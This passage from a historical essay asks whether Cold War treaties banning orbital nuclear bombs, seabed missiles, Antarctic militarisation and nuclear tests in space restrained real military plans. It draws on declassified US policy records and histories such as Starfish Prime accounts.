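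The assurance argument depends on which source is right. If Kennedy meant what he said, the American promise did not depend on the Soviet one, and the ban prevented nothing on the American side. If the policy paper better reflects American policy, Soviet restraint was a condition of American restraint, and an agreement that encouraged both could have made a difference. A remark at a press conference is weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, and Kennedy's successors could have decided otherwise. But it is at least as strong as the evidence from Gilpatric's warning, which was also a public statement with a political purpose.

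Resolution 1884, which the General Assembly adopted on 17 October, did not ask states to stop developing or building orbiting nuclear bombs. American officials later expected Moscow to cite this omission in defence of its own orbital rockets, according to a National Reconnaissance Office document. The resolution also left the Pentagon free to keep studying the idea.

### Whether the United States gave anything up

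One sentence in the history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency strongly supports the sceptics. In explaining why the United States sought a ban, the history says that the country "had no military nuclear plans for this environment". The admission is striking because the agency had promoted the ban and had every reason to describe it as an achievement.

But the sentence is too sweeping. The Air Force had studied orbital bombs for years, and the United States had exploded nuclear weapons in space and was preparing nuclear missiles to destroy satellites there. The statement can be true only if it means nobody had approved a plan to station weapons in orbit. The historians who wrote it worked from ACDA's own files and did not try to use other agencies' archives, so they were poorly placed to know what the Air Force wanted.

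McNamara gave a different impression in his budget testimony in early 1963, after Gilpatric's speech and Kennedy's approval of a ban. He said the Pentagon was still studying nuclear weapons in orbit. If it found a military advantage in them, he said, "we want to have the capability to put one quickly in space", and the Pentagon was working on this. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* cites his testimony as a sign that support for the weapons persisted.

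McNamara's testimony is better read as hedging. He had not found a military advantage, but he wanted to be able to act quickly if he did. He did not say what work was under way, and it may have been little more than studies and the development of rockets the country needed anyway. But his testimony showed that the official judgement against orbital bombs was provisional.

The sceptics have the stronger case for the United States in 1963. The weapon had not gone beyond concept studies, and the civilians in charge had objected to it for reasons that did not depend on a ban. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, which is sympathetic to legal limits in space, describes the later treaty as "foreclosing unattractive avenues for military competition".

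Defenders of the ban can still claim that it removed an option senior American officers wanted to keep, and that Kennedy imposed it against their advice. They can also appeal to the lock-in argument, since the Joint Chiefs might have been right that orbital weapons would improve. Events up to 1963 cannot show whether the promise would have held once the weapons improved.

Neither side can settle the matter from American files alone, because the ban also applied to the Soviet Union. The United States had better missiles and a large submarine force, so an orbital bomb was an inferior option for it, but the Soviet Union might have found one more attractive. When Gromyko accepted the ban, the Soviet Union had three orbital missile designs in progress or about to begin, and it did not cancel them all.

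## Whether missiles on the ocean floor were a live option before 1971

Missiles on the ocean floor were a more remote prospect than bombs in orbit. The declassified American policy papers show no sign that either superpower had gone beyond concept studies by the time of the Seabed Treaty. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted a ban in 1968 and 1969 because they thought the United States might one day need the ocean floor more than the Soviet Union would.

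### Four designs and no budget

On 14 May 1968 President Johnson's senior officials on arms control discussed a proposal from ACDA, the arms control agency, to ban weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed. ACDA's director, William Foster, asked General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, exactly which systems the Pentagon was considering. Wheeler named four, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968):

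- ULM, a submarine platform carrying ICBMs
- Turtle, a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom
- Sinbad, a three-part submersible whose middle section would stay in position while the end sections provided transport and support
- Rocksite, a system of tunnels for missiles in capsules

Wheeler added that none of them was in the Pentagon's five-year programme, though they might become desirable. He gave each only a few words, and the policy papers contain almost nothing about who had worked on the designs or for how long. ULM, the design that least needed the ocean floor, was almost certainly the Undersea Long-range Missile System, which the Navy later developed into the Trident submarine.

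Better evidence comes from a memorandum by Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, which Nitze (1968) enclosed in his *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*. According to the memorandum, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs agreed with the other departments that the ban would not prohibit any weapon in the Pentagon's "current or projected" plans. The Pentagon was arguing against the ban, so it had good reason to mention a funded project if it had one.

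The technology was also primitive. Nitze told the May meeting that by 1969 the United States would be able to go down 4,000 feet. Edward Wenk, a government adviser on ocean policy, pointed out that Nitze was referring to one small experimental submarine, which had cost $60 million, and that a working weapon would cost vastly more. The ocean floor lies about 12,000 feet down on average, so most of it was out of reach. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested using the tops of underwater mountains. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, agreed that these sites might be attractive but said they would be very expensive to use. He doubted that anyone could study the idea in detail when people knew so little about the deep ocean.

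The evidence about Soviet plans is thinner and comes from American intelligence. In April 1969 the Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union had "little or nothing" on the seabed to inspect, according to papers sent with Ware's *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (1969). Soviet archives could still reveal studies like those Wheeler listed, or something more advanced.

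### Why submarines were the better choice

Clifford's memorandum also records agreement that most fixed weapons at sea would cost more than submarines or missiles on land. The United States already had missile submarines, so an ocean-floor force would have needed some advantage over them.

A missile on the ocean floor was unlikely to be better hidden than one on a submarine. An enemy who finds a submarine can lose it again when it moves, but a missile fixed to the bottom stays where it is. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, thought the United States would detect a large Soviet deployment but might miss a few weapons. A force small enough to escape notice would have added little to a fleet of submarines. However, Helms was talking about American searches. The Soviet Union may have been worse at searching, which would have favoured an American force. Intelligence analysts also thought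 that tunnels dug from the shore would be harder to detect.

Missiles on the ocean floor would have been harder to repair than those on a submarine, which can return to port. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) warned that inspectors trying to enter an installation at great depth would face serious danger, lengthy preparations and perhaps a need for equipment built for that one installation. Repair crews would have faced much the same difficulties.

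Hornig argued that a submarine's crew guards its missiles, but a government with missiles on a distant stretch of ocean floor would need another way to protect them from theft and accidental triggering. It would also need a communications system to control them, which an enemy might detect. He doubted that the United States would want many nuclear weapons so far from its shores.

The treaty's coastal exemption provides a check on this reasoning, because missiles close to a superpower's own shore would have been legal and also the easiest to guard and repair. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, Smith (1969), Foster's successor, forwarded a paper that counted the exemption as an advantage of the ban, since it left the United States many thousands of square miles to use if it ever needed them. Neither superpower is known to have based missiles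 there during the Cold War, which suggests that something other than the treaty kept them off the ocean floor. The check is imperfect, because a narrow coastal strip is easier for an enemy to search. Nitze had also argued that the United States would not want its missiles in a small area close to cities.

### What the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep

Nitze defended the option by arguing that the Soviet Union had more land and the United States had better access to the sea, so the sea was a better place for American nuclear weapons than for Soviet ones. Wheeler asked his colleagues to think 20 years ahead, when improved Soviet weapons might make the ocean floor a desirable place for American missiles. The other departments accepted that geography made seabed weapons more attractive to the United States than to the Soviet Union. This was a much better argument than the one the chiefs had offered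 in 1963 for putting small nuclear weapons in orbit.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were still only arguing to keep an option open. In April 1969 they wrote that it was "premature to decide" whether the United States should put weapons on the seabed, and that a treaty threatened possible future programmes rather than current ones. They nevertheless thought it had "a potential for grave harm".

Much of the harm they feared had little to do with missiles on the ocean floor. At the May meeting Wenk asked whether the ban would apply to a Polaris submarine at anchor, and Rusk thought it would be a problem for one anchored permanently. Nitze later proposed wording to better protect what he called "various operating options" for submarines. The Pentagon also worried about straits. The United States was preparing to accept territorial waters twelve miles wide if other countries guaranteed free passage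 through more than 100 straits that wider claims would enclose. If it accepted a twelve-mile line in a seabed treaty first, it might lose a bargaining chip. These objections concerned things the Navy already used, and careful drafting could meet most of them.

Rusk asked why the reasons for closing Antarctica and outer space should not apply to the seabed. He thought missiles there would be futile and very expensive, because both sides already had enough weapons to destroy each other. Soviet missiles on the ocean floor would be aimed at American cities, and American missiles there would not change that.

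His reasoning supports a ban on grounds of cost, but it weakens the assurance argument, which requires each side to want the weapon if its rival has it. According to the paper that Smith forwarded, the United States would not need to answer a Chinese deployment in kind, because its existing weapons gave it "overwhelming retaliatory power". It probably would not have needed to match a Soviet deployment either, since American submarines could retaliate whatever lay on the ocean floor. The paper warned that seabed weapons could lead to "distorted threat perceptions" and exaggerated responses, which might start a competition that nobody wanted, but it mentions no American plan to match Soviet missiles on the seabed.

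Supporters of the ban also pointed to the danger from smaller nuclear powers. ACDA suggested that a country with only a few nuclear weapons might use them as crude mines, and Smith's paper mentioned nuclear blackmail in local conflicts. Nitze replied that countries do not ordinarily lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would be ineffective in wartime. The ban would have been weakest against the countries that most worried its supporters, since American analysts also thought they had a minimal chance of detecting unattended nuclear mines, and officials did not expect China to sign.

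### How the ban became a narrow one

The first American proposal, made by senior State Department officials in 1966, was to demilitarise the seabed altogether. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), serious discussion "halted abruptly" when Nitze told the department that the United States absolutely had to keep SOSUS, its network of underwater listening devices for tracking submarines. ACDA began again in April 1967 with a narrower proposal to ban only weapons of mass destruction.

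In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to consider reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. In June 1968 the Soviet Union called for a ban on all military uses beyond territorial waters. Most of President Johnson's officials wanted to reply by offering to negotiate the narrower ban proposed by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford and the Joint Chiefs objected, and Johnson refused to approve anything until the departments reconciled their views. On 25 June he approved a weaker statement, which asked the disarmament committee in Geneva to define the factors "vital" to an agreement. At the end of September the American delegation still had no firm position.

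The Pentagon's resistance delayed the United States only by months. Moscow turned its proposal into a draft treaty in March 1969, and American officials did not want it to be the only draft. In April the *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written by two members of Nixon's National Security Council staff, reported that the Joint Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument over whether to have a treaty. The staff was advising the chiefs to fight over its wording instead, by asking for a ban on fixed weapons only, a coastal zone of three miles rather than twelve, and no provision for inspection. Keeny and Halperin thought none of the disputed points was "of overriding importance".

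The Pentagon had long held that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection, but the chiefs took the opposite position on the seabed treaty. The Soviet draft offered reciprocal inspection, and ACDA wanted to accept. The United States, however, had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, and the chiefs did not want a treaty that could create pressure to reveal their locations or purposes. This suggests that the chiefs cared more about protecting those installations than about catching a Soviet missile on the ocean floor.

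The American draft of May 1969 followed the chiefs' advice on all three points. Washington told its diplomats that the draft would not affect surveillance or missile submarines, and that banning only fixed weapons would protect the option of mobile ones. The United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft on 7 October, according to NTI. The final treaty has ACDA's twelve-mile zone and allows inspection by agreement, so the chiefs lost on the zone and got only part of what they wanted on inspection.

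Each superpower began by proposing to ban what it could most easily do without. The Soviet Union proposed a full ban, which would have required it to give up little but would have required the United States to give up SOSUS. The American proposal left SOSUS and the submarines alone and banned weapons that the Pentagon was not planning to build. The final treaty prohibits only what both governments had offered to give up, which closely matches the sceptics' view of how such treaties are made.

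### How governments judged the result

Many governments outside the two alliances had wanted a broader ban. At a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in August 1968, a number of developing countries sought to prohibit all military uses of the deep seabed. Latin American, African and Asian governments also wanted to keep the subject in the UN, where they could put mass pressure on what some called the "mad arms race", rather than send it to the smaller committee in Geneva. American officials expected the narrower treaty to disappoint these governments. Smith's paper predicted that it would not satisfy demands for comprehensive restrictions, and that India, Brazil and Sweden would keep pressing for harder measures such as a ban on all nuclear tests.

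These governments had reason to suspect that Washington preferred an easy subject. In 1968 ACDA, which supported a complete test ban against strong opposition from the Joint Chiefs, proposed emphasising the seabed and two other measures "in order to deflect attention from the comprehensive test ban". In March 1969, in another *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, Smith (1969) told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item at Geneva that appeared negotiable. Officials chose the subject partly because agreement on it would be easy, which is the kind of selection that Downs and colleagues warn about.

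Governments that wanted a wider ban obtained a promise in Article V that the parties would continue negotiating further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but no later treaty has extended the prohibition. The General Assembly approved the final draft on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, so many governments that had asked for more evidently thought the narrow ban was better than nothing. FAS lists El Salvador and Peru as the opponents, with Ecuador and France abstaining. The three Latin American countries all claimed waters 200 miles from their coasts, so they were probably more concerned about the twelve-mile boundary than about the weapons. France had earlier suggested keeping all arms off the seabed. *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971* (Barry 1972), published in the Naval War College Review, has the subtitle "A Superpower Symbiosis".

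The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 on 15 February 1972, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 460* records. Congress had been less united in 1968. Senator Claiborne Pell had proposed his own treaty to ban weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, while other members feared that the government would rush into placing the ocean floor under international control. The final treaty avoided that dispute by expressly leaving law-of-the-sea questions alone. It also banned nothing that the armed forces were using or had budgeted for, so a senator could vote for it without believing that it had stopped a weapon.

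## Military rivalry in Antarctica before the 1959 treaty

Antarctica differs from orbit and the ocean floor because armed forces were already there when governments negotiated the ban. Between 1943 and 1953 Britain, Argentina and Chile sent warships, soldiers and marines to support rival claims to the same land, and they twice used force. The United States and the Soviet Union kept no strategic weapons on the continent and had no known plan to put any there. The Antarctic Treaty therefore froze a territorial dispute that had already turned violent and banned weapons that nobody was about to deploy. The case that it restrained real military activity is much stronger for the dispute than for the weapons.

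### Three claims to one peninsula

Britain, Chile and Argentina disputed ownership of the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Britain claimed it in 1908 as part of the Falkland Islands Dependencies. Chile claimed much of the same area in 1940, and Argentina followed in stages during the 1940s. *Frozen Empires* (Howkins, 2008), a history of the dispute, describes how each government tried to prove its title by sending expeditions, building bases and delivering legal protests. Because an occupied hut was evidence of ownership, each country had a reason to build its own and object to the others'.

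Britain's Cabinet approved a secret expedition, Operation Tabarin, in January 1943. Lieutenant-Commander James Marr's party sailed in November and set up two permanently occupied bases early in 1944, one of them on Deception Island, which has the best natural harbour in the region. The men reported the weather, which helped Allied shipping, and provided a postal service. But their main task, rather than fighting Germany, was to strengthen Britain's territorial claim against the rival claims of Argentina and Chile.

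Operation Highjump was far larger and had little to do with this quarrel. The US Navy took 4,700 men, 13 ships and 33 aircraft south in the summer of 1946–47 to test whether it could operate on that scale in polar conditions. It also photographed much of the coast from the air. The ships had left by the end of February 1947. The treaty's ban on military manoeuvres would rule out a repeat unless the real purpose was research, so the Navy lost a training ground, but it could practise the same skills in the Arctic.

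### The naval declarations

By late 1948 British officials were worried about the Falkland Islands themselves. President Juan Perón's government was campaigning loudly for both the islands and Antarctica. The British embassy in Buenos Aires passed on an unconfirmed report that the Argentine army held sealed orders to mobilise that December, when Argentina would occupy the Falklands. In November 1948 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, and his Argentine counterpart agreed to avoid naval demonstrations in the Antarctic.

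On 18 January 1949 Britain, Argentina and Chile told each other that they foresaw "no need to send warships" south of 60 degrees that season, apart from customary routine movements. According to Hansard (1949), the record of British parliamentary debates, a peer asked two weeks later whether the declaration kept the Royal Navy out of those waters. The Lord Chancellor replied that it did not, and that the sloop HMS Sparrow was already there or on its way.

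The three governments renewed the declaration every year until the treaty. The declaration suited Britain, whose navy was overstretched, and in 1949 British officials tried but failed to remove the exception for routine movements. All three countries continued to send warships. When an MP asked whether Chile had broken the declaration, a minister answered that the Chilean naval force was within its terms (Hansard, 1951).

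Howkins thinks the declaration effectively held the number of naval ships at its 1947–48 level. If so, it restrained the three navies a little, but the rivalry moved ashore. From 1950 Perón set out to cover the peninsula with bases. He gave the leading role to an army officer, Hernán Pujato, who sailed in a chartered ship because the Argentine navy would not supply one. The Lord Chancellor had made clear that Britain also remained free to open new posts.

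### Shots at Hope Bay

At the end of January 1952 a civilian British survey party arrived at Hope Bay, on the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, to rebuild a base that had burned down in 1948. The party found Argentines building huts 400 yards away. On 1 February the Argentine commander warned the British that he had orders to stop them, by force if necessary. When they kept unloading, his men fired machine-gun bursts over their heads, surrounded them with rifles and forced them back to their ship. Sir Miles Clifford, the governor of the Falkland Islands, told London that this "presumably constitutes act of war".

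Argentina apologised at once. Its foreign ministry said the commander had orders to use force against civilians who tried to land, but only to protest against landings by naval or military personnel. It said these orders were meant for countries not party to the naval declaration. The British embassy believed this, but Clifford did not. If the explanation was true, the declaration had some influence on Argentina's orders, but not enough to protect unarmed surveyors.

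Clifford sailed south in the frigate HMS Burghead Bay, and the British rebuilt their hut under the protection of its guns. Nobody was hurt, but the shooting made both governments more aggressive. Perón welcomed the returning sailors as heroes and said that servicemen could be forgiven for too much energy but never for weakness. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, decided to have a frigate patrol Antarctic waters each season.

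J. S. Bennett of the British Colonial Office suggested an agreement that shore parties would carry no weapons except for harmless purposes, such as shooting seals to feed the dogs. The Foreign Office rejected the idea because it was sure that Argentina would refuse and that a refusal would make matters worse. Seven years later, Britain and Argentina both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which demilitarised the whole continent.

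### Marines on Deception Island

Argentina and Chile each put up a new hut on Deception Island early in the 1952–53 season, beside the airfield that the British used for reconnaissance flights. On 15 February 1953 about 35 Royal Marines landed from the frigate HMS Snipe, demolished both huts and arrested the two Argentines they found. The British charged the men with trespassing, took them to the Falklands and sent them home.

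Chile came closer to fighting over this than Argentina did. On 31 March its foreign minister, Arturo Olavarría, told the American ambassador that Chile must restore its hut "even if it costs us our whole fleet", and that armed ships were already heading for Punta Arenas in the far south. He also planned to invoke the Rio Treaty, the inter-American mutual defence pact, which would have forced the United States to choose between Britain and its Latin American allies. Olavarría lost his post the next day in a cabinet crisis. President Ibáñez did not want military action and dropped the threat.

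The British raid also shows that a government's intentions can change within a few years. In November 1948 a Labour Cabinet decided against using violence in Antarctica, but less than five years later, under a Conservative government, British marines pulled down huts there. A sceptic examining British policy in 1948 might have concluded that a treaty would have nothing to restrain.

### What freezing the claims achieved

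Both clashes happened while the naval declaration was in force. The declaration limited warships, but each country still had reason to build bases and remove its rivals' bases. The treaty addressed that reason by freezing the claims. After 1961 a government could still build a base, but neither building one nor removing a rival's gave it any legal advantage. The three claimants have not used force against one another on the continent since.

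The treaty may not have ended the rivalry alone, because the dispute was already easing. The Argentine armed forces overthrew Perón in 1955. In the same year Britain asked the International Court of Justice to settle the claims, but Argentina and Chile would not accept its jurisdiction. Howkins argues that the scientific results of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, then helped to convince Britain that keeping the peninsula to itself was not worth the cost. On this account, Britain's signature partly reflected an earlier loss of interest.

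This is harder to say of Argentina and Chile, which Howkins describes as reluctant collaborators in the treaty. Both had spent years building bases to strengthen their claims, and both had to accept that further building would no longer do so. The concession was limited because they kept their claims, but they still wanted what they gave up.

The United States also gave up a plan to claim territory in Antarctica. In June 1957, President Eisenhower's advisers adopted a policy of announcing a claim once this would no longer risk disrupting the Geophysical Year, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). A claim would have reversed the American opposition to dividing up the continent, which Muntean (2025) traces back to the 1920s in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*.

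The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported an American claim in Antarctica. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that the Navy was spending heavily on its station at McMurdo, in territory claimed by New Zealand. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records his worry that the country might be "building a house on someone else's lot". But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought an American claim would immediately provoke others. The treaty then prohibited new claims. This is the best evidence that it restrained the United States, since the claim was government policy and not just one officer's proposal.

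### The Falklands War

The 1982 war is a hard test of the treaty's freeze on claims, because two rival claimants were fighting over nearby islands. Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April and seized South Georgia the next day. Britain recaptured both in a war that killed about 900 people. The last Argentine party surrendered on 20 June on Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary. Neither country attacked the other's stations south of that boundary. Also in June, delegates from both countries attended talks in New Zealand on Antarctic minerals.

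We would expect this if the treaty had taken Antarctica out of the quarrel, but there are other possible explanations. The war took place in autumn and early winter, when sea ice makes the peninsula difficult to reach. Both countries also cared more about the Falklands than about Antarctica, even before the treaty. A British official wrote in 1949 that his government was committed to defending the islands because people lived there and because Bevin had warned Argentina that an attack would mean war. British policy in the Antarctic territories at the time was to put up with Argentine bases.

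The 1982 Falklands War still counts against the view that the treaty merely recorded the end of a dispute. Britain had used marines to remove two huts in peacetime in 1953, but Britain and Argentina left each other's Antarctic stations alone while they were at war. The two decades before the war may be better evidence, because either side could have reached the other's bases in many of those summers. The Falklands dispute got worse over that period, but the Antarctic one did not return to violence.

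### What the continent was worth to the superpowers

In April 1948, *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State* (Forrestal, 1948) reported the American Joint Chiefs' opinion that Antarctica was "of little apparent strategic value to the United States now". Its main value was in science and weather data. The Chiefs worried more about what an enemy could do there. If the United States lost the use of the Panama Canal, its ships would have to sail around Cape Horn, within reach of forces based on the Antarctic Peninsula.

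Forrestal nevertheless opposed demilitarisation. The State Department had drafted two versions of an article for a joint administration of the continent, and he asked for the one that allowed military measures for the continent's defence rather than the one that banned military establishments. The Pentagon wanted to keep an option that it had no plan to use, as it did with the ocean floor twenty years later.

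Civilian leaders were even less interested. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records Eisenhower saying in January 1956 that he did not want reconnaissance in Antarctica beyond what science required. At the June 1957 meeting, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about what Antarctic policy would cost his department.

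The Soviet Union had five bases in Antarctica and was building a sixth, a larger effort than any other country's except the United States'. But the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) reported no evidence of current Soviet military interest beyond the potential value of the scientific data. Analysts thought it possible but unlikely that the Soviet Union would test missiles or base submarines and aircraft there.

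The record of the National Security Council meeting on 6 March 1958 shows that Dulles wanted Antarctica demilitarised because he thought the United States, like Australia, should worry about military bases there over "the next twenty years or more". He compared Antarctica with Alaska, which few people had thought useful when the United States bought it. He had at first shared the Joint Chiefs' wish to exclude the Soviet Union from any Antarctic organisation, but changed his mind because he saw no way to remove the Soviet bases without force.

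Admiral Burke opposed the plan, mainly because he did not trust the Soviet Union and did not want it to have a voice in running Antarctica. When Eisenhower raised the danger of a Soviet base, Burke replied that he doubted bases there were practicable. So he did not think the agreement would deprive the United States of a useful weapon or protect it from a Soviet one.

Donald Quarles, who forbade Air Force planning for bombs in orbit that year, warned more generally that enforcing an agreement would be expensive and that the United States would bear most of the cost. Dulles answered that any such expense would probably come decades later. Quarles replied that the United States should conclude an agreement when it proposed to enforce it, not years earlier. The Council nevertheless adopted the policy that Dulles supported. This deliberate choice to ban bases before anyone wanted them fits the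 defenders' account of why governments make such treaties, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would ever have built any.

A Soviet station in Antarctica could have raised tensions even if it had no military use. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* warned that, at a time when people were "missile-jittery", a station less than 1,500 miles from South America might alarm governments there. The treaty's inspection rights addressed this fear directly by allowing Argentina and Chile to send observers.

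### Whether anyone planned nuclear tests

The United States gave up slightly more by accepting the ban on nuclear explosions than by accepting the ban on bases. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, finds that Washington at first opposed the nuclear ban, hoping to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests in Antarctica. He attributes the ban's inclusion in the treaty partly to the anti-nuclear movement.

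The 1959 conference also considered a weaker rule on nuclear explosions. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* describes an Australian and Argentine proposal to allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union wanted to remove this exception, arguing that it would undermine the treaty's commitment to peaceful use and complicate inspection. The final text bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

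The United States is not known to have chosen a site or approved a budget for a nuclear test in Antarctica, so the ban ruled out a possible test rather than ending an existing programme. Americas Quarterly correctly describes the continent as the world's first nuclear-weapon-free zone, but no country had to remove a nuclear weapon to create it.

### Dual-use stations and the limits of demilitarisation

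Current doubts about demilitarisation mostly concern equipment with both civilian and military uses. A ground station that receives research data from satellites can also serve military satellites. Western analysts have raised this possibility about Qinling, a station that China opened near the Ross Sea in February 2024, because of its position south of Australia and New Zealand. Inspectors can enter a station and see an antenna, but they may not be able to tell who uses the data.

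American officers recognised the difficulty of separating civilian from military use before the treaty existed. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that Burke asked for a careful definition of "demilitarization" because a civilian airfield is easy to convert to military use. General Eddleman suggested banning only purely military activity, and the State Department's representative agreed. The following month, the CIA noted in an estimate that Antarctica might become useful for monitoring reconnaissance satellites.

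The treaty likewise allows armed forces to support research. American military aircraft still supply stations there, and the armed forces of Argentina and Chile run several of their own. None of this is evidence of a breach. A military satellite link at a research station would be harder to judge, because the treaty bans "measures of a military nature" without specifying whether collecting or relaying data counts as one.

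Nuclear technology raises a similar problem. According to a recent white paper from Kobe University, the Antarctic rules ban nuclear explosions and waste disposal but otherwise give little guidance on reactors, nuclear-powered ships or field instruments that run on radioactive material. The US Navy operated a reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. A reactor that heats a research station could also power a large radar.

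The ban on bases, fortifications and weapons tests, the activities that worried Dulles, appears to be holding. Current concerns are about surveillance and communications, which are harder to police than a garrison because governments can carry them out from existing stations. They are also much more useful to a modern military than anything the superpowers considered building in Antarctica in the 1950s.

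## Nuclear explosions and nuclear anti-satellite weapons in space before and after 1963

The 1963 test ban stopped something both superpowers were already doing, so it is a better test of restraint than the ban on bombs in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* counts five American and four Soviet nuclear explosions in space between 1958 and 1962. Neither country has exploded a nuclear weapon there since. Both had good reasons to stop without a treaty, especially the damage these explosions did to satellites. But both kept testing for months after learning of that damage, so the treaty probably also helped stop them. It did not prevent the United States from keeping a few nuclear missiles ready to attack satellites in case the Soviet Union put bombs in orbit.

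### Argus

Late in 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore nuclear laboratory in California, thought of a way to defend the United States against missiles. A nuclear explosion gives off large numbers of fast electrons. He reasoned that if a bomb went off above the atmosphere, the Earth's magnetic field would trap these electrons and spread them into a shell around the planet. A dense enough shell might disable any missile that flew through it.

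Eisenhower approved the Project Argus experiment after a briefing in March 1958. The planners had to hurry because the United States agreed that summer to join a moratorium on nuclear tests from the end of October. A Navy task force fired three nuclear-armed rockets between 27 August and 6 September, and the Explorer 4 satellite measured the radiation. *Shooting Down a "Star"* (Chun, 2000), a history of an early American anti-satellite weapon, gives the yield of the first bomb as two kilotons, a small fraction of Hiroshima's.

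The magnetic field trapped the electrons, as Christofilos had predicted. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported that such electrons might damage equipment in space and make the region temporarily lethal to people. But these small bombs added only what one Pentagon official called a "teaspoonful" of radiation to the natural belts around the Earth, and nobody built a shield.

### Starfish Prime and the damage to satellites

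The largest American test in space, Starfish Prime, took place on 9 July 1962 Greenwich time (8 July in Hawaii). A Thor missile from Johnston Island, an American possession in the Pacific, carried a 1.4-megaton warhead to a height of about 400 km. The military wanted to know how such an explosion would affect missiles, satellites and communications.

Some of the harm was immediate. Gamma rays from the bomb knocked electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the moving electrons produced an electromagnetic pulse, a brief, powerful burst of radio energy. The pulse blew fuses and put out hundreds of street lamps in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

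Most of the damage to satellites came later, from trapped electrons. The fragments of split atoms left by a nuclear explosion are radioactive and give off fast electrons as they decay. Air soon absorbs these electrons near the ground, but in space almost nothing stops them. The Earth's magnetic field makes them spiral towards one pole, turn back where the field grows stronger, and travel towards the other, while drifting around the planet. A single explosion can therefore fill a belt around the Earth, and a satellite on the far side may pass through it several times a day.

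The electrons knock atoms out of place in a satellite's solar cells, which then produce less power. Some pass through the satellite's skin and damage its electronics. Because the damage builds up, a satellite may work normally at first and fail weeks or months later. Scientists who met at NASA's Goddard centre after the test estimated that, in the core of the new belt, a billion electrons would strike each square centimetre of a satellite every second. At that rate, a satellite that spent an hour a day there would receive 3.6 trillion hits per square centimetre daily.

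The trapped electrons harmed Telstar 1, an early communications satellite. NASA launched it on 10 July, a day after the explosion, so the pulse cannot have harmed it. The explosion also shortened the useful lives of some other satellites to a quarter or a fifth of what their owners had expected.

Historians give different totals for the satellites damaged. Buono names six, including Telstar, the Soviet Kosmos 5, and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1. Chun counts only three, but two of these are secret Air Force satellites missing from Buono's list. Adding them to Buono's six gives eight, the figure Porteous uses. She also reports that the artificial radiation lasted five years, so it outlasted most of the satellites it first damaged.

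### The Soviet K tests

The Soviet Union had followed Argus closely. Its engineers were developing System A, a defence of Moscow that would use nuclear explosions to destroy incoming missiles, and they needed to know whether the explosions would also disable the system's own electronics. On 27 October 1961 they exploded two 1.2-kiloton warheads, K-1 and K-2, above the Sary Shagan test range. A year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, they exploded two 300-kiloton warheads over Kazakhstan, timed so that ICBMs would fly through the debris. The electromagnetic pulse from one of these, K-3, fused about 560 km of overhead telephone lines and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

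Some lists give five K tests rather than four. The series did include five, but only four were in space. The fifth, another 300-kiloton explosion on 1 November 1962, took place about 59 km up, well below the 100 km that most people treat as the edge of space.

### Why the explosions stopped

Starfish Prime gave both superpowers a selfish reason to stop nuclear explosions in space, because both had lost the use of satellites and were sending people into orbit. Within a month of the test, Kennedy told his senior officials not to conduct any test that might interfere with astronaut Wally Schirra's flight, and asked which of the remaining tests they could drop. He worried that radiation might make a journey to the Moon impossible. He also saw little point in explaining the problem of electrons to the Soviet Union if the United States then added more of them.

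But Kennedy did not stop high-altitude testing altogether. The United States exploded more weapons within weeks of Schirra's flight on 3 October. Chun puts two of them at about 100 km, a quarter of the height of Starfish Prime. Self-interest seems to have made Kennedy more careful about which tests to allow.

The Soviet record is a stronger objection to an explanation based on self-interest alone. Soviet diplomats and cosmonauts had denounced Starfish Prime, and the cosmonaut Gherman Titov called the American resumption of testing an "act of sabotage in outer space". Yet a little over three months after Starfish Prime damaged Kosmos 5, the Soviet Union exploded its own large weapons in space. Soviet leaders evidently thought the information about missile defence was worth the risk to satellites, at least for explosions smaller than Starfish Prime.

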